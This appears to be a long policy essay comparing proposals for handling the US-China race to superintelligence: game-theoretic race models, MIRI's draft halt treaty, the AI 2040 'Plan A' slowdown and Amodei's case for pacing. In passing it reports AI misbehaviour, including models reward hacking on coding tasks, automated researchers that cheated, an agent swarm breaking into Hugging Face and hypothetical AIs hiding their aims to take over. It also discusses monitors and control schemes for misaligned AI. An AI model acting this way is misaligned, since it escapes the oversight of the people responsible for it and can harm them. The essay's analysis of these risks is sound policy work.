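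*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk of losing control must be to turn the race into a trust dilemma. It compares building alone with a world where nobody builds. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 percent risk. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent, and if it is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't change the threshold, which depends on whether a country would build when its rival doesn't, but it does affect how much trust the two sides need.

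Katzke and Futerman can avoid giving a probability partly because they assume that states want only to survive, so winning offers little except protection from a rival. On that assumption, even a small risk of catastrophe is a good reason not to build alone. A leader who also wants world dominance or faster economic growth might accept a small risk. One commenter on the post added that an individual leader might see superintelligence as a way to avoid dying of old age. The post's author doubted that people in government think about this when they decide.

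A state's position in the race also matters. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and find four possible situations, only one of which is a trust dilemma. In the other three, both states pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races.

Their equations can be applied to two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. If a safe loss counts as zero, both states will race unless catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, and above that each will pause whatever the other does.

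Now suppose that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and that one state, the leader, would win 88 percent of the time if both raced or both paused. The leader should pause, because it will probably win anyway and has a lot to lose. The laggard should race, because cutting corners while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Assuring the laggard that the leader won't cheat wouldn't help, because that fear isn't why it races. Getting it to pause would take a better offer, a credible threat or a greater fear of catastrophe.

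In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race between two firms that can react to each other's choices over time. The firms risk a shared disaster whenever AI capabilities get ahead of safety. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome in their main analysis. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, as in a trust dilemma. If it is high, only restraint is stable. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but hidden capabilities make it harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly suggests that adding cumulative existential risks to a model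 of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

In all of these models, which game the countries are playing depends partly on the level of risk. Katzke and Futerman don't specify that level, so their argument alone can't establish that the race is a trust dilemma for states that want more than survival.

### Could the advantage build up slowly?

Katzke and Futerman's claim that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely depends on that advantage arriving quickly. A country might instead pull ahead over several years, with time to test each system before building the next. In a footnote, they call this less likely because the losing states would see it coming and could interfere, and because the benefits of gradual progress would probably spread across borders before anyone got far enough ahead.

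*Against racing to AGI* supports the second reason. It suggests that dominance may require being many steps ahead, so a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A lead that large would be hard to build, because catching up is often easier than pushing forward and a rival can steal the leading model.

The first reason is weaker because it assumes that interference would work. If China couldn't stop an American project without risking nuclear war, it might have to accept a slowly growing American advantage. The United States could then have both a decisive lead and time for alignment, which is close to what Aschenbrenner hopes for. But he also expects a very fast intelligence explosion, so the argument about speed still applies to his forecast.

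Superintelligence might also provide no decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, both the trap and the main reason to race disappear.

### Whether governments believe the risk

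Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand what superintelligence could do for their military power. The trust dilemma also requires governments to believe that superintelligence could be dangerous to the country that builds it. A government might easily accept the military benefits but dismiss the danger. If it thinks its own risk of losing control is zero, the decision rule favours building whenever there is any chance that a rival will build superintelligence and then either use it to dominate other countries or lose control of it.

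Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and say his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also think many leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely but also leave countries less prepared for an AI system that escapes control.

"The Manhattan Trap" finds no clear sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. It also points out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd if it were in a race. If this is right, China may be less likely to build superintelligence first than American officials assume, and restraint would be less risky. But the paper warns that American talk of a race could push China into one.

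Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the risk more seriously. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence comes from before the current American administration, and a country gives up much less by signing a declaration than by giving up a lead. The forum post's author adds that Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but isn't sure what to make of it.

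It also isn't enough for one government to be worried. An American president who fears superintelligence but thinks Chinese leaders don't will expect them to build it, and may decide to build it first. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep speeding up until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, which would require each side to understand the danger and know that the other does too.

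## The case for a halt: when no achievable lead is long enough

If any superintelligence would escape its builder's control, no country could gain by building one first. Several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believe this is true now and may remain true for decades. Rob Bensinger argued for a halt on these grounds in his reply to *Situational Awareness*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and four of their colleagues have drafted a treaty to bring about a halt.

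Bensinger agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence looks more like 5 or 15 years away than 50, that it could kill everyone, and that AI companies aren't serious about the danger. They disagree about whether anyone can learn to control it in that time. Bensinger thinks that if superintelligence were 50 or 150 years away, controlling it would be a realistic prospect. If alignment needs even fifty years of ordinary research, a country with a two-year lead would have to do that research 25 times faster than usual, but Aschenbrenner expects automation to speed up AI research about tenfold.

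Bensinger also thinks Aschenbrenner's plan needs too much to go right. He compares it to a thirty-digit combination lock that a government bureaucracy must open within a few years, inventing several scientific fields on the way. Governments ban things all the time, he says, and a ban can work even if they overreact. This somewhat understates the difficulty of a ban, which would have to hold everywhere, possibly for decades.

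### Why the methods must work the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone, or to resist attempts to change its goals. Researchers can learn from a failed alignment method only before that point, because a later failure would leave no survivors. They therefore have to develop their methods on systems too weak to win a conflict with humanity, and those methods have to work the first time they are used on a system that could win one.

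The book's online resources illustrate the difficulty with an example about a colleague called Bob. Someone considering making Bob dictator of the country might first make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still remove him, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army. A reader quoted this passage in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critical response by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI.

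Researchers could try to fool an AI into thinking it has a real chance to take over, or look inside it for signs of what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both tests depend on a theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking will change as it gets smarter, and nobody can test that theory safely in the conditions that matter. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but those engineers had reliable theories of what they were building, which AI researchers lack.

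So the winner of a race would lose too. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, answers people who want the "good guys" to get there first by saying that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." It also compares AI companies unfavourably with the operators of Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and safety manuals.

The case for a halt combines the need to succeed the first time with the claim that success on weaker systems provides too little evidence about the dangerous ones. If good results on weaker systems reliably carried over to stronger ones, developers could advance slowly and arrive with methods that worked. Aschenbrenner accepts something close to the need to succeed the first time, but wants careful tests before each increase in scale rather than a halt.

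The book compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where it is. If each new rung had a 5 percent chance of being the top, climbing ten rungs would carry a 40 percent chance of disaster, whether the climb took one year or ten. If the climbers used the extra time to learn something that halved the risk at each rung, the total would fall to 22 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the climbers can learn enough on the lower rungs, so they want everyone to stop until someone understands the ladder.

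### What the treaty would ban and check

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compared four futures, including one in which states sabotage one another's projects and one that resembles today's light regulation. They concluded that only a halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Their team then published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defend the treaty in a shorter conference paper with the same title.

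The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in nearly every other country. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how close present systems are to that capability, the practical limits apply to training. They are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

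| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum, by the estimates Scher and colleagues use. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

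Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. An illegal training run on unmonitored chips would be slow, because 16 H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

Limits on chips wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that AI needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 60,000 times less in ten years, far below the threshold for reporting a training run. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient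 AI chips. It allows AI for narrow purposes, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

To enforce the research ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to watch. But it concedes that a handful of people could pursue a different approach to AI on ordinary computers without anyone noticing. Officials would also find it hard to decide which alignment research to allow. RLHF began as safety work but made language models far more useful, and it isn't obvious whether the ban should cover a similar discovery.

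### Who enforces it, and when it ends

National intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would do much of the checking, and whistleblowers would be entitled to asylum. A country could face up to 20 short-notice inspections a year and would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

But each of these inspections needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The council also needs consensus to rule that someone has broken the treaty, so the accused could block that too.

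Either country could still act alone. If a member has credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, the draft allows it to take "Protective Actions", which range from hacking to military strikes on data centers. Except in emergencies, these are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions, and they must stop once the threat is gone. Members agree in advance not to treat a measured action of this kind as aggression. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and the country that took it may also have a veto there.

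Enforcement between the two great powers would depend on much the same threat as MAIM. The treaty would add numerical limits, so each side would know better what might provoke an attack. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Others could still strike it if it tried to build superintelligence.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have a record of several years of solving alignment problems and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Lifting the restrictions would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project.

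These conditions are difficult to reconcile with the argument for the halt. If success on weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones, it is hard to see how a record built on weaker systems could justify going ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably want a theory good enough to predict the behaviour of an untested system. That condition is much harder to meet than several years of good results, and it could keep the halt in place for a very long time.

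### Many chances, or only one?

Barak rejects the sharp division into before and after. He expects AI to improve continuously, with different skills passing human level at different times. He also expects people to use AI to defend themselves and study the risks along the way. He thinks humanity will get many chances to make AI safe long before a mistake could end the world, but could still waste them all.

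His argument relies on AI systems being imperfect at everything they do, including hiding their intentions. If models tended to pursue their own goals in secret, he would expect some to act too early or get caught. Many companies will release many models, and it seems unlikely to him that all of them would behave perfectly for years so that some successor could take over. Researchers would see increasingly large failures and could learn which methods keep working as models improve.

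Others in the discussion answered that even continuous progress has to produce a first system capable of winning, and nobody can repeat that test. Kokotajlo agreed with Barak that progress will probably be fairly continuous, but he expects it to be fast. He doesn't expect an AI to seize its company's data center, get caught and leave people with a useful lesson before another one succeeds. He said that if he expected several such incidents, he would agree that people would have several chances to learn.

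Barak also complains that no evidence from today's systems could change the authors' minds, since they would dismiss all of it as predating the dividing line. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, similarly criticised the book's case for doom as "unfalsifiable". One of Barak's critics named some evidence that would help, such as safety tests that models almost never fail or a complete explanation of how the old model GPT-2 Small works, but said that even this probably wouldn't change their overall view.

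Lawfare's review says the book's thesis is unproven because it depends on open questions, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity. That seems right. All the evidence so far comes from systems that couldn't have overthrown humanity, and people can reasonably disagree about how well it applies to systems that could. The book gives good reasons to distrust this evidence but not to ignore it, and its near-certainty of failure needs more support than those reasons provide.

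### Can researchers solve alignment during a halt?

Barak thinks researchers learn about risks and remedies from existing AI systems, especially once people are using them. If he is right, a halt would eventually leave researchers with nothing new to study. For the same reason, some people doubt the value of stopping early, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that a pause made little sense in 2023.

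The treaty partly answers this objection. Researchers could keep studying existing models, which they don't yet understand well. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty's technical body could also authorise some special training runs for safety research. But researchers still couldn't study the stronger models in which new problems might first appear.

A halt would also rule out Aschenbrenner's plan to have more capable AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that such a plan might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They argue that the first human-level systems might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They also doubt that people could trust or control the early systems well enough to get useful work from them. That doubt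 looks weaker after the 2026 experiments at Anthropic, in which automated researchers did better than people at fixing known faults, though some cheated.

### Would a halt hold?

Aschenbrenner objects that the temptation to break out of a treaty would be too strong. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a University of Texas review that is otherwise sympathetic to the book, also doubts that anyone can delay superintelligence everywhere until alignment is certain. Those who worry least about the danger are the most likely to break a halt, so a failed halt could leave superintelligence with the least careful developer.

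Scher and colleagues agree that a partial halt would fail in this way. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so they want global enforcement. Their treaty would let countries keep their AI chips so that people can go on using AI, but they admit that a country that openly broke the treaty might then move quickly. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a violator could need a decade or more to rebuild.

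AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* points out that people often treat the difficulty of coordination as a reason to give up, yet meet enormous technical problems with enthusiasm. The essay argues that slowing AI down is not obviously much harder than building safe versions of machines that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone builds dangerous ones. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss a treaty without trying to get one, but it doesn't show that a treaty would last.

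Like deterrence, a halt would hold best if American and Chinese leaders both believed that nobody could control superintelligence. A leader who thought control was difficult but possible might secretly try to achieve it first, and would suspect the other side of doing the same.

### If alignment is merely hard

Suppose alignment needs eight more years of careful work, and most of what researchers learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. A two-year lead would still be too short without a lot of help from automation, so Aschenbrenner's plan would remain risky. But a halt of several decades would be far longer than necessary. A negotiated slowdown of about ten years, such as the one in "AI 2040: Plan A", would fit better.

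Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a pause of only five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. They want governments to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and leaders could end the halt early. They also argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. This is a good reason to reduce the risk, but whether a halt would reduce it more than a slowdown depends partly on how long each could last.

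Each additional year of a halt gives a secret project more time to succeed. If a treaty had a 3 percent chance of failing each year, its chance of failing would be 26 percent within ten years and 60 percent within thirty. If alignment takes eight years, most of the risk of a thirty-year halt would be unnecessary, but if it takes thirty, ending the halt after ten could be worse than accepting that risk. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may eventually have to choose between the danger of a secret project and the danger of building superintelligence themselves.

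Governments could start before settling this. MIRI's suggested route to its treaty begins with tracking chips, setting up secure lines between American and Chinese officials, giving notice of large training runs and testing ways to verify limits. A ten-year slowdown would need nearly all of these steps too.

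## AI 2040: Plan A: a verified slowdown to buy about ten years

Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* have since proposed a ten-year slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until about 2040. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues present it as a scenario in which the two governments reach a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. They don't predict that the deal will happen, but they try to predict what would follow if it did.

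Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment with enough time but won't have enough on the present course. He explained why in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview at the end of that month, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The scenario gives an American president four other options. In Plan D, companies race at full speed. In Plan C, they give up a few months of their lead for safety, much as Aschenbrenner advises. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects, and Plan S shuts down the development of new models, as MIRI wants.

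### How the agreement would work

Plan A would ban intelligence explosions. Companies could keep improving AI, but they couldn't let AI systems automate the research as fast as possible, so progress would stay near its pace over the last couple of decades. In the scenario, AI matches top human experts in almost every profession by the mid-2030s. Development then stops at that level until governments think it is safe to go further.

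Each country would declare where its AI chips are and let foreign inspectors visit the sites. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centers, so inspectors could ignore laptops and small servers. The first verification equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center. Each government would regulate its own companies while foreign governments watched.

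Data centers that serve customers would stay private, but those that train new models would publish live activity logs. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this the "beating heart" of the proposal. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. Companies would still keep the trained models private, so that terrorists couldn't strip out the safeguards. Kokotajlo prefers this transparency to monthly visits from auditors, because a company could do something dangerous as soon as the auditors left.

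Open research would also let other companies and countries catch up, and AI would spread quickly through the economy. Factories can produce chips and robots much faster than the human population grows, so in the scenario the economy is growing by around 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping the supply of chips and robots and selling permits for them. The permit revenue funds a citizens' dividend, which people need because only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

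The new computing power would make a renewed race much faster. If a country was a year away from superintelligence in 2029, the data centers it had built by 2033 might cut that to a month. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's new data centers if the deal broke down. The chips might need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. The United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia, say, and China could build them in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory.

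Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. It would be safer than the original in one respect, because the two countries would agree in advance on what each could destroy and how.

### What researchers would do with the time

The first job would be to control AI systems that might be misaligned. Several models from different companies would monitor everything an AI did. Teams would also train AIs to get past the monitors, then fix the weaknesses they found. Kokotajlo thinks this can work for AI at about human level, because human experts can still judge what the right behaviour would have been.

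Researchers would probably find that their models were misaligned and try to change them. Some of this work would be ordinary. AI companies now train models on some coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly, so cheating is the only way to earn a reward. Companies try to remove these problems, but doing so isn't their highest priority in a race. With more time, they could clean up the data, improve their methods for reading a model's internal activity, and redesign training so that models relied more on written reasoning.

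Kokotajlo expects a couple of years of this, with enormous investment, to produce expert-level AIs that really are honest and cooperative. Researchers would have evidence from inside the models that the AIs weren't plotting, and textbooks explaining how each part of training had shaped them. He calls this alignment "non-robust" because a model might still behave badly in a situation nobody had tested, or make a mistake when designing its successor.

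These AIs would then do most of the remaining research. Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could finish it in ten years, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could finish in a few. They might prove that a system will always behave as intended, perhaps by replacing neural networks with a different design. They might also build a chain of trust, in which people trust one generation of AI enough to let it design the next.

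As in Aschenbrenner's plan, the hardest step is deciding whether the first AI models used as researchers are honest. Kokotajlo says his contacts at MIRI expect officials to get this wrong and approve models that only seem aligned. Ten years would give people more chances to find the mistake, but they might stop looking if everyone believed the models were honest.

### How anyone would know it was finished

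Plan A has no simple test for whether AIs are good enough to take over the work. Ideally there would be a mathematical proof, but Kokotajlo accepts that there may be no robust solution to prove. Without a proof, people would have to use their judgment. Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt's alignment roadmap for the project, summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, gives one standard. The AIs should be aligned, wise and competent enough that each generation would make the next one better in all three respects.

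Wisdom would be especially hard to check. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the people behind the scenario says AIs might be able to solve nearly all the remaining philosophical problems, but concedes that this ability may not come by default. He wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

National regulators would make the decision, and Kokotajlo's biggest worry is that they will approve something dangerous. He hopes open research would help, because rival companies would have both a reason to look for flaws in a safety case and the data to find them. That would be an improvement on the committee in *AI 2027*, which had to rely on OpenBrain. But if the rivals had all used the same tests, they might share blind spots.

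If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, governments could extend the pause indefinitely, so the plan depends less on Kokotajlo's guess about how long the work will take. A long extension would be difficult, though, because by then the world would have far more chips and many countries would have expert-level AI.

### Why ten years and not three months

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes about three months to produce an aligned model. Kokotajlo now says that three months is nowhere near enough and that even a year probably isn't. Both scenarios rely on AI to do most of the alignment research, so greater help from automation in *AI 2027* can't alone explain the difference.

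Part of the explanation is that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a hopeful branch of a forecast, in which OpenBrain needed a quick fix to stay in control. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation, so it shouldn't depend on that kind of luck.

Kokotajlo also gives technical reasons to expect a longer delay. Developers can't just fix failures as they appear, since a misaligned model might hide them. Several new kinds of AI may emerge on the way to superintelligence, and developers might have to stop, reassess and sometimes start again with each one. Safer designs may also be less efficient. In one of his examples, a model that reasons in readable English is five times less efficient than one that doesn't. A company with a rival two months behind could hardly accept that penalty, but after a few years of building data centers, it would easily have enough computing power to make up the difference.

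Larsen and Greenblatt's roadmap, a rough draft, describes what they would do with less time. They imagine a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. It keeps improving its models until they are just capable enough to take over safety research, uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, and then hands the research over to them. Larsen and Greenblatt expect this plan to be very risky, and write that misaligned AI taking over is "arguably the most likely outcome".

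Ten years is partly just a round number, though Kokotajlo says the team's modelling gave a similar best length. He would adjust it as evidence came in, waiting longer if alignment was going badly or society couldn't cope with the changes, and going faster if alignment looked good and the agreement was about to collapse.

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between these considerations. Suppose the agreement has a 3 percent chance of failing each year, and that failure always ends in disaster. The chance that alignment remains unsolved starts at 80 percent and halves every three years if research goes quickly, or every six years if it goes slowly. The table gives the chance that the agreement lasts and researchers solve alignment in time.

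| Length of delay | Success with quick research | Success with slow research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 64% | 47% |
| 10 years | 68% | 55% |
| 20 years | 54% | 50% |
| 30 years | 40% | 39% |

A ten-year delay does well in both columns. Halving the speed of research lengthens the best delay only from about eight or nine years to about twelve, because a longer wait gives the agreement more time to fail. A longer delay would look better if destroying the new data centers made a failure less disastrous.

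### Cheating in secret and in the open

The team worked through a scenario in which the Chinese Communist Party hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project like this would have too little computing power to beat the open projects within a couple of years, though it might become dangerous over decades. The open projects could also speed up if necessary to stay ahead. The follow-up post *additional research for plan a* says that many on the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain quite uncertain.

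Some people think a small secret project could succeed quickly. Kokotajlo replies that if someone could build superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, today's companies could probably do it in a few months with theirs, so anyone who believes this should worry even more about the present race. He is right that the present race would be worse, but the secret project would still be a serious problem for Plan A.

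A new algorithm could also make large data centers unnecessary. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post expects open research to help someone find one, and wants to restrict what researchers can tell one another. Kokotajlo answers that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases, though he is open to stricter rules if there were a way to limit the harm. Another commenter says that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about the algorithm, each could run it secretly. The plan depends a good deal on such breakthroughs remaining rare among projects with much less computing power than the leading ones. They seem to be rare, according to a reply in the discussion of *introduction for and reactions to plan a*.

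Open cheating might be harder to stop. Tom Davidson, who wrote a critique of the plan, points out that a country could break the agreement and bet that nobody would respond. If the United States destroyed China's new data centers, China would destroy the American ones, and both economies would suffer enormously. Kokotajlo replies that the plan makes retaliation this damaging on purpose, because he wants governments to destroy data centers only to prevent something even worse, not over a trade dispute.

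But he accepts that this could fail. An American company might publish a fairly convincing safety case and start an intelligence explosion, and other countries might decide it would probably be fine. They would then lose their best chance to stop it, and the extra chips would make the explosion faster than without a deal.

Davidson would limit the growth of computing power and let algorithms improve instead. If the agreement broke down, countries would still need years to build more data centers. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods. More computing power would also help developers use safer designs. His argument seems to depend on whether governments would destroy the data centers. If they wouldn't, Davidson's version is probably safer.

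### Power, lost benefits and the pace of change

Plan A would let governments decide which AI research is safe, and a president who wanted to become a dictator might abuse that power. Kokotajlo thinks the present race carries a far greater risk of dictatorship. During an intelligence explosion, a company six months ahead could have vastly better AI than anyone else, while at a slower pace the same gap would matter much less. Open training records would also make it harder for a company or president to give AI systems secret loyalties. He doesn't claim that these protections are enough. In one of the team's tabletop exercises, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

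Delaying superintelligence would also delay its benefits. Kokotajlo replies that expert-level AI could already provide many of them, with the economy doubling every year. That is a good answer for material wealth, but a less complete one for discoveries that only superintelligence could make. Someone who might die before 2040 could reasonably object to waiting for those.

Other critics think the plan goes too fast. A commenter who worked on the scenario would rather gain 15 to 30 years by restricting computing power, or aim for a halt of more than 25 years. Another wants time to raise human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence, because people may be as far from understanding alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. Kokotajlo thinks raising intelligence across the whole population would take at least 30 years, and probably much longer.

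He is very sympathetic to a full shutdown and compares even Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He objects to Plan S mainly because a new president might end it before researchers made much progress. The team saw something similar in roughly two of its ten or so exercises based on Plan A. In the one he describes, governments restricted computing power without requiring open research, and the restrictions left few people able to work with advanced AI. Alignment had barely improved when a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. These exercises depend heavily on the players' assumptions, but they show how a delay could be wasted.

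### Would the two countries agree?

The team members put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and expect to win in the long run. They might change their minds if they saw more failures, or realised they wouldn't catch up before superintelligence arrived. The United States would offer China access to American research methods but keep its advantage in computing power.

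Some conditions for a deal have improved. By September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But chip smuggling could prevent an agreement. If China's government doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove that it has no secret project, even if it wants to.

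Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should start by regulating its own companies, for example by making them use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. China might catch up a little, but he expects it to slow down as well, because much of its progress comes from copying American work. If he is right, a unilateral slowdown would shrink the American lead much less than Aschenbrenner's argument suggests.

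### If alignment proves easy

Kokotajlo says he would still favour Plan A if AI systems were very easy to control. Perfectly obedient superintelligence could give a few executives or one president power over everyone else, and other countries might go to war to prevent it. A slower pace and open research would address both dangers.

This argument strongly supports some of the plan, but doesn't fully support the ten-year delay. If researchers solved alignment in 2031, governments would need another reason to wait until 2040. They might want time to share power more widely, help people who had lost their jobs or let other countries catch up. A leader who trusted American institutions and wanted American dominance would probably rather go ahead. Ordinary Americans who feared a dictatorship could still prefer to wait, and so could nearly every other country.

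## Pacing the frontier: a leading developer argues for slower progress

Plan A begins with a deal between two governments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants AI companies to start slowing down before there is such a deal. Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies, so he can follow some of his own advice, and others can check whether he does.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, set out a three-step plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on 30 November with principles for a law and a list of measures that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training and improving their models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so.

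### Why he changed his mind

Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could compete at the frontier and get the others to adopt safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top". In the November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Those companies then took more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

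Amodei still believes in the theory, but two things convinced him in 2026 that care wouldn't be enough without more time. One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. He thinks that using AI this way could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

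The other is the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It did little damage, but he argues that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he doesn't treat this as one company's failure.

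This argument needs a weaker assumption than *AI 2027* does. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is dangerous because it schemes and hides its aims. Amodei's swarm could be more dangerous than the one in July without being more misaligned or better at hiding it, because the same fault does more harm as capabilities grow. Capabilities are also growing faster than before.

### What he expects from a year or two

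According to Amodei's November essay, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

Amodei also thinks today's models are unusually good to learn from. The September essay calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

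This is also why he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one. He asked then what anyone would do with the extra time. That year's models couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

That is reasonable for alignment research, because nobody in 2023 could have studied a swarm of agents that breaks into websites. But Amodei also wants to slow down to give society time to decide how to use AI, and that reason applied in 2023 too. His earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If institutions are that slow, they needed to start early, and governments didn't need better models to begin writing laws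 or working out how to verify a treaty.

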